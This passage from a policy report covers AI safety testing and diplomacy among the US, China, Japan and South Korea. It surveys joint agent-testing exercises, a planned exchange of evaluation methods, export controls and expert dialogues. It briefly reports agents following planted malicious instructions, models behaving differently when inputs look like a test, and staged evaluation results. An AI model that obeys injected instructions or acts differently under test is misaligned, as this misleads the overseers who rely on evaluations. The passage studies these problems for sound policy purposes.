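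The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists South Korea among the other participants.

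The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Japan and South Korea. The United States remains a member of the network but is not on the lists for the second and third exercises.

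Singapore led the part of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese, although no institute from China took part. Japanese and Korean staff translated the material into their own languages, graded the results and checked Singapore's grading of the English runs. The Korean staff also varied the settings to see what changed.

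The agents did badly on the safety tests, passing about 40 per cent in English. This was slightly more than in the other languages overall, though in some categories their results in English were no better or even worse. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. An earlier exercise, in which models only held conversations, had produced rates of up to 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The models are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

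The testers used two other models as automatic judges and had people check their verdicts. One judge's verdicts differed from those of the human graders in about 23 per cent of cases, and the other's in about 28 per cent. In most languages the automatic judges were more lenient than the people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

In an example with invented numbers, human graders call 400 of 1,000 runs safe. An automatic judge disagrees with them on 230 runs, passing 190 that they call unsafe and failing 40 that they call safe. The judge therefore reports a pass rate of 55 per cent, while the graders report 40 per cent. An American team with human graders and a Chinese team with an automatic judge could then report results 15 percentage points apart for the same model, and each might well suspect the other of cheating even if neither had.

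Britain led the other part of the third exercise, on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the testers raised the "temperature", which makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. The models solved almost no further tasks when the testers doubled the amount of text a model could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words). Faults in the test environment turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks, so the scores may have been too low.

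An evaluation score from another government is hard to use unless the receiver also knows the settings, the grader and what went wrong. Test methods are therefore worth sharing even when a government shares nothing else.

### The exchange that Bessent announced

In his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent listed testing among the subjects of the new AI dialogue. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he said they had agreed to set up the incident channel, and the difference in wording may be deliberate. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes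 the exchange as something the governments plan to do.

The Chinese side has been vaguer. In September Xinhua said the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which could include testing but need not. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention test methods. The two sides agreed at that meeting to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could include testing, but neither government has said that it will.

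Bessent didn't mention the exchange in the interview that AsiaOne reported the day after he returned. There is no public sign that the two sides have shared documents or that their testers have met. This may have happened privately, though a government that had announced the plan would have had some reason to announce the result. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

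In a simple first exchange, each side could send the other the testing guidance it has already published, and the two could then meet to answer questions. The American team could share NIST's guide to automated testing, on which the network's document builds. The Chinese team could share the standard that companies follow before they offer a chatbot to the public in China. That standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90 per cent. It mostly covers what the chatbot says, including about politics.

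The United States and China mean different things by testing a model before release. American officials worry most about cyberattacks and weapons, while a Chinese company can satisfy China's content rules without showing that its model could not help a hacker. An American official who heard that a Chinese model had "passed its safety tests" might wrongly conclude that it had been tested for these risks. A meeting to clarify what each country tests for would be worthwhile even if neither disclosed any results.

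As a next step, both sides could test the same public model. In a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. For AI, CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each download the same open model, run an agreed set of fraud tests and compare their logs. This would resemble the network's exercises, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its secret models.

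### Leaks, staged results and propaganda

Sharing any of this could leak capabilities. The risk is real for elicitation and for tests of dangerous skills, but small for a shared glossary or a fraud test. Leaders in a technology have sometimes accepted such a risk. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety techniques cannot be shared without also sharing capabilities. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful.

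*Staged results* are a bigger problem, because the receiver usually can't check them. A government could test a weaker version of a model, run twenty tests and report the best five, or let the developer train on the questions beforehand. The model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Researchers are working on audits whose results outsiders could verify, and there are early designs for secure environments that would let each side hide its questions or its model from the other. Rivals can't yet rely much on either. A simpler solution for downloadable models is to publish the method and let the other government repeat the test.

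Governments may also use *tests as propaganda*. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security findings may well be right, but a Chinese official who read that announcement would hesitate to send CAISI anything that might appear in the next one. Bessent gave such officials another reason to hesitate when, in the interview after Shenzhen, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

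Sharing methods without results avoids most of these problems because there are no scores to stage or put in a press release. The drawback is that neither side learns what the other's tests found, which its officials would most want to know in an emergency.

Governments could reduce this drawback by agreeing on methods now and sharing results only when necessary. For example, both sides could agree on a cyber test with four levels. If a Chinese model later escaped, Beijing could tell Washington that the model had reached level three, and American officials would know roughly which networks to protect. Without the agreed test, the same message would mean little to them. Reporting a level also reveals less than reporting an exact score. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let foreign aircraft take photographs only with sensors of a fixed resolution. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published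 results in coloured zones of rising risk, so the format would be familiar to Chinese testers.

Beijing could still lie about the level, but it would have less reason to once the model was loose, because American investigators would soon see what the model could do.

### What export controls do to technical exchange

American export controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, so Washington has to consider whether any joint work would help China catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced China can buy under licence, and that Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for it. Talks on testing have to continue during this dispute, under the same Treasury secretary.

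American export controls have a limited effect on evaluation sharing because they generally do not apply to information that is already public. CAISI can therefore publish a method and China can use it. The controls do apply to private exchanges of restricted technology, and researchers who work with Chinese colleagues have to check lists of controlled items and their partners' backgrounds. This favours open publication over closed workshops, at least for methods and benign test sets.

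Chip shortages could also distort the results. A strong agent may need a lot of computing power to show what it can do, and testers who set the limit on computing power too low will underrate it. The models in the third exercise gained almost nothing from a higher limit, but the testers warned that more capable ones might. A Chinese laboratory short of chips could therefore report in good faith that a model was less dangerous than an American team had found.

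Access to models is also unequal. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so CAISI could test DeepSeek's without asking permission. The strongest American models run only on their developers' servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. If the two governments agreed to give each other equal access, the United States would be giving up much more than China. It is unlikely to agree while it regards its lead as a matter of national security.

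It is hard to say how far the controls have already reduced contact between scientists. Bucknall and colleagues show that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common country of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and that it stayed ahead. But their figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they show little about what happened after the United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022.

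### Could Japan and South Korea connect the two sides?

Japan and South Korea both have the skills for this work. Japan helped lead the exercise on languages, and the South Korean institute did some of the more technical work in the exercise on agents. A model that is safe in English may be less safe in Japanese, Korean or Chinese, so testers who know those languages need to check. All four countries have an interest in this, and tests of fraud or false information in several languages are among the least sensitive joint projects they could take on.

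Japan's and South Korea's alliances with the United States limit what they could pass between Washington and Beijing. In October 2025 each signed a technology agreement with the United States that provides for cooperation between its institute and CAISI. Beijing would have to assume that anything it told the institute in Tokyo or Seoul might reach Washington, and Washington would worry about what its allies passed on to China. Neither would trust a go-between with results on dangerous capabilities or with access to a model.

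The alliances are much less of an obstacle to sharing public methods, because no confidential information is involved. South Korea is better placed than Japan, since its relations with Beijing are less strained and it has already hosted the network. Its institute could invite Chinese laboratories to a workshop on testing agents in Asian languages, using a downloadable model that each participant could run itself. All participants could receive the results on the same day, so that none would depend on Seoul to report them fairly. Japan could take part as one of several testers, which would spare both Tokyo and Beijing a bilateral meeting on AI.

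Singapore might be able to invite a Chinese team more easily than Japan or South Korea could. It led the fraud part of the exercise on agents, belongs to the same network and has no defence treaty with Washington. Japan and South Korea would lose little by letting Singapore issue the invitation, and a Chinese team might take part sooner. The two countries could supply the translations and graders, as they did in 2025.

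## Expert dialogues: what participants from the four countries judge feasible

Scholars, former officials and serving diplomats from the four countries meet regularly in unofficial talks. Serving officials attend Track 1.5 talks in a private capacity, while Track 2 talks include no serving officials. Participants mostly favour starting with subjects of low political sensitivity, such as terminology and a narrow channel for AI incidents. They disagree about alliances and about how far to keep AI apart from nuclear weapons. Their views are useful evidence of what governments might accept, but hosts tend to invite people who already believe in dialogue, and meetings that include all four countries have published little about AI.

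### The oldest regional forum

Susan Shirk, a China specialist, founded the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue in 1993 while directing the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which still runs it. Diplomats, defence officials, military officers and scholars attend from China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. North Korea has attended irregularly, most recently in 2016, according to IGCC's own history of the dialogue, *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*. Everything is off the record, so officials can try out ideas without committing their governments, but outsiders know about the meetings almost entirely through IGCC.

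Since 1997 each government has also usually sent one defence official and one serving officer to a separate defence session. They have discussed budgets and new weapons and visited military sites. In 2011 IGCC added an index that ranks the countries by how open they are about defence. By this measure, openness fell significantly between 2016 and 2019, while the officers were still meeting, and recovered modestly by 2022.

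The best-attended meeting, in Tokyo in May 2024, had 65 participants. At the next one, in Singapore in September 2025, Chinese participants denied that their country wanted to replace the United States as a global leader. Others accused Beijing of profiting from the existing order while campaigning against it. Ryan (2025) reports in *What Era Are We In?* that the session on confidence-building measures was among the more hopeful, which surprised the participants. Ryan names no particular measure, so this is only weak support for any of the four candidate AI measures.

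The latest meeting took place in Seoul on 23 and 24 July 2026. *Rival Blocs?* (Shingler, 2026) describes arguments over whether to give up North Korean denuclearisation as a goal, and a sharp disagreement between Americans and South Koreans about returning American tactical nuclear weapons to the peninsula. Shirk reminded participants that a main aim of the dialogue had been to prevent two hostile blocs, and said "it looks like we do have two hostile blocs". In interviews recorded around the meeting and published as *A Sea of Uncertainty* (Da, Greitens and Suzuki, 2026), AI came up only briefly, as a feature of modern war.

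### Two smaller four-country meetings

The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organisation, held a closed Track 2 conference in 2025. Of the 32 listed participants, five worked at institutions in China, six in South Korea and three in Japan. One Russian joined online, and the other 17 belonged to American organisations. In *Unlocking Cooperation*, Thornton and Sparkman (2025) present their own notes, which the participants did not approve as a consensus.

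One Chinese participant suggested starting with "non-contentious" subjects such as maritime security, climate change and pandemics, though maritime security fits that list poorly given the record around the Senkakus. Another participant proposed crisis simulations backed by working groups. People from all sides wanted official lines of communication reopened but admitted that this would be difficult at present. The notes contain no discussion of AI.

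The East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue is closer to a civil society campaign. Its hosts are the Union of Concerned Scientists from the United States, the New Diplomacy Initiative from Japan and Korea Diplomacy Plaza. Chinese experts attend, but there is no Chinese host. The first meeting, in Tokyo in 2023, brought together more than 33 people, along with six Japanese and South Korean legislators. *Great Power Competition is a Dead End* (Kulacki, 2023) makes the organisers' own view clear.

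At the 2025 meeting, a Chinese specialist said that most Chinese companies cared more about immediately useful products, such as robots, than about superintelligence. Kulacki writes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) that the participants produced "dozens of concrete steps", including some on AI. But the *Joint Statement on 2025 East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2025) contains no AI measures, and only the meeting's three hosts issued it, so it is hard to tell what the Chinese participants accepted.

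### Tsinghua's dialogues and the two glossaries

The most detailed work on AI has come from bilateral talks. Since October 2019, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams had agreed by spring 2024 that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

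Participants also found that they used the same words differently. In a discussion published by Brookings (2025), participants recalled that the lack of shared definitions had kept each side from understanding the other's views precisely. A single agreed definition for each term might have been too vague to use, so each team wrote its own glossary and the teams compared them. The American glossary appeared in August 2024. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

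The differences begin with the word *weapon*. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American entry divides them into lethal and non-lethal. If Beijing promised to automate only "defensive" weapons, American officials would need to ask which weapons it counted as defensive.

Some of the American definitions are directly relevant to incident notification. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two kinds of "out of control" military crisis. In the first, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In the second, a government has used an AI system, perhaps deliberately, and leaders can no longer tell which actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side is escalating intentionally. An agreement that covered only malfunctions would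 leave out much of the second kind.

Glossary definitions also make poor reporting thresholds. The American team defines a catastrophic risk as one that could permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or make half its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. In Japan, a fifth of the population is about 25 million people. None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to that, though several were serious enough to justify a call between governments. The definitions are also unofficial, so neither government has to use them.

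CISS held four similar dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. In one scenario, military software mistakes a civilian ship for something else. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) lists as a main concern the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to communicate after such an incident. Participants wanted to work in phases, giving priority to technical faults and mutual understanding while building up information exchange about incidents. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, which suggests that few had attended.

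### What should come first?

Chinese experts generally want to begin with the least sensitive subjects, though they disagree about what that means for AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from CISS, Sun Chenghao advises the Chinese and U.S. governments to build on their existing nuclear statement and not to rush into substantive military talks. Sun sees more room for progress on civilian subjects, such as loss of control and biological risks. Qi Haotian of Peking University would make military AI a core issue in security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons.

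Qi also makes the most specific proposal for an incident channel. Governments would use it only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and would handle the wider crisis elsewhere. A first message would include the time, the sector affected, any signs of deception, the steps taken to contain the problem and the sender's confidence about who was responsible. Including attribution goes further than Karson and Koh, who want to keep arguments about it out of the channel. Admitting that responsibility is still unknown could calm a worried government, but a guess that later proved wrong would damage trust in the channel.

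American experts have been more willing to start with military questions. The Brookings team recommended that the first official talks cover both how to avoid unintended escalation and threats to hospitals and power grids. Another group, from the Federation of American Scientists, Nagasaki University and the Carnegie Endowment, focused on equipment and procedures. It commissioned papers from American, Japanese and South Korean authors and from specialists on China and Russia, and held workshops in Seoul and Tokyo. Wolfsthal, Dalton and colleagues (2025) take sole responsibility for the conclusions of the group's report, *A Joint Set of Recommendations for Avoiding Nuclear Danger in Northeast Asia*, so the conclusions do not carry Chinese endorsement.

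Their best idea is a message system like the one between Washington and Moscow, in which text appears on a screen in the other capital without anyone picking up a telephone. National academies of science could run a trial network for some months while officials watched, before any government committed to it. The system would ensure that messages arrived, but not that anyone replied. Wolfsthal and colleagues argue that silence is informative, though Beijing's past silences have been hard to interpret. They also want governments to make the existing maritime agreements and hotlines work before expanding them.

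Experts from China, Japan and South Korea reached a similar view at a forum in Shanghai in May 2025. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *Understanding and Recommendations for Strengthening Resilience in East Asia* (2025) records their advice to strengthen existing bodies instead of "blindly establishing new mechanisms". They wanted the three-country secretariat in Seoul to take on political dialogue, and saw AI governance as a promising field for institutional cooperation. The forum is evidence for including Japan and South Korea in confidence-building measures, but no Americans were present, so participants did not have to address the US alliances with the two countries.

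### Alliances, and whether AI can be kept separate

Chinese participants at several meetings described cooperation among Washington, Tokyo and Seoul as an attempt to contain China. Thornton and Sparkman record unanimous support for that cooperation, but this presumably refers to a session their conference held without the Chinese participants. Da Wei, the director of CISS, was more conciliatory in Seoul, saying that China should not force the United States out of the region or destroy its alliances. In return, he wants Washington to give China "room", above all over Taiwan.

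Two experts from Japan and South Korea, both US allies, differ on how a deal between Washington and Beijing would affect their countries. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo fears that Japan could become "a victim of that stability" if China demanded a smaller American presence in return. Chung-In Moon, an emeritus professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, expects good relations between the two powers to give South Korea more freedom. Two people's views are limited evidence, but they suggest that an AI channel limited to the United States and China would worry Tokyo more than Seoul.

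No dialogue has settled whether to discuss AI separately from other disputes. Separate talks would protect work on AI from arguments about Taiwan or missiles. Some experts discuss AI with other technology disputes. An October 2025 meeting in Beijing covered AI, semiconductors and mobile networks, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). This approach brings in people who understand the industry, but it also means discussing AI safety alongside export controls. The European scenario of the misidentified ship involves both software and a naval encounter, which suggests that separate talks would still need a shared procedure for emergencies.

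### Ranking topics from documents

No published survey seems to have asked experts from all four countries to rank AI measures. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest systematic evidence, comparing official and company documents from the United States and China. The researchers collected 44 texts in April 2024, read them in the original languages and coded passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

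Overlap was at least moderate in every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak, and it was strong on transparency towards users. Reliability was also a common concern, which is mildly encouraging for evaluation sharing. But the rating measures whether two countries write about a problem in similar terms, and countries that do so may still refuse to exchange test results.

The method has other weaknesses. The team used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones and did not formally measure agreement between coders. A large share of the American material came from Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI. Bucknall and colleagues, who ranked areas of technical cooperation by risk, did not try to estimate the benefits. A government therefore cannot use either ranking to decide which measure to try first.

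### Did the talks lead to official measures?

IGCC calls its dialogue the precedent for the Six-Party Talks. Both had the same six member countries, a grouping IGCC had envisaged ten years earlier. In August 2003, North Koreans attended the dialogue in Qingdao a few weeks before the official talks opened. In April 2006, the chief American, South Korean and North Korean negotiators attended the Tokyo meeting while the official talks were stalled.

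These facts support the more modest claim that the dialogue gave the negotiators a useful place to meet. North Korea had stayed away from the dialogue's regular meetings until October 2002. The official talks followed its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and any negotiation about its weapons would probably have involved the same neighbours. The Tokyo meeting did not bring a quick breakthrough either, since Pyongyang tested a long-range missile that July and a nuclear device in October. IGCC credits Chinese diplomacy with bringing North Korea back to the talks.

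The dialogue can keep contact open after official talks break down. In October 2009, six months after leaving the Six-Party Talks, North Korea sent a delegation to the dialogue's meeting in California, including its foreign ministry's head of North American affairs.

The Tsinghua-Brookings talks may also have influenced policy. Their participants had agreed on human control of nuclear decisions at least six months before Biden and Xi did. Washington had already taken that position publicly in 2022, so any influence would have been on Beijing. The talks could have reached the Chinese government through CISS, which does research for the foreign ministry, but no public document traces the wording from CISS to the ministry. Qi says such talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

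| Unofficial work | Later official step | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, from 1993 | Six-Party Talks, 2003 | North Korea's treaty withdrawal |
| Agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, by spring 2024 | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Existing American policy |
| CISS essays proposing an AI incident channel, June 2026 | Agreement to set one up, September 2026 | Earlier American proposals and official talks |
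| Regional principles of cooperation, 1997 | None known | |
| US-Chinese glossaries, from 2024 | None known | |
| Call for a stronger three-country secretariat, 2025 | None known | |

An official step followed in three of these six cases, but no one can show that the experts caused it in any of them. People are more likely to remember and publicise ideas that governments took up, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

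### Who gets invited

A simple calculation shows how invitations can distort the result. Suppose that 30 per cent of a country's security experts support an AI incident channel, and that supporters are four times as likely as sceptics to receive an invitation and accept it. Their share of the seats is then

0.3 × 4 / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 63 per cent

and a minority view has become a comfortable majority. The numbers are invented, but the organisers of the Quadrilateral Dialogue openly set out to oppose great-power competition, and few people who favour it would spend three days in Tokyo hearing that they are wrong.

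The dialogues also share participants, so several reports of the same opinion may not be independent. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, and Qi both attended the National Committee's conference and contributed to the 2026 essays. The director of CISS spoke for the Chinese side in the Seoul interviews. Chinese scholars with official commissions may be a fair guide to what Beijing would tolerate, but they are less free to depart from its position. American participants can speak more freely but may have little influence on the current administration.

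The experts' doubts deserve more weight than their enthusiasm. Sun favours cooperation, yet considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term. The officials who would have to sign such agreements are unlikely to be more optimistic than experts who want them. The experts' support for a narrow incident channel is weaker evidence of what is feasible, because the people most likely to object to it probably did not take part in the dialogues.
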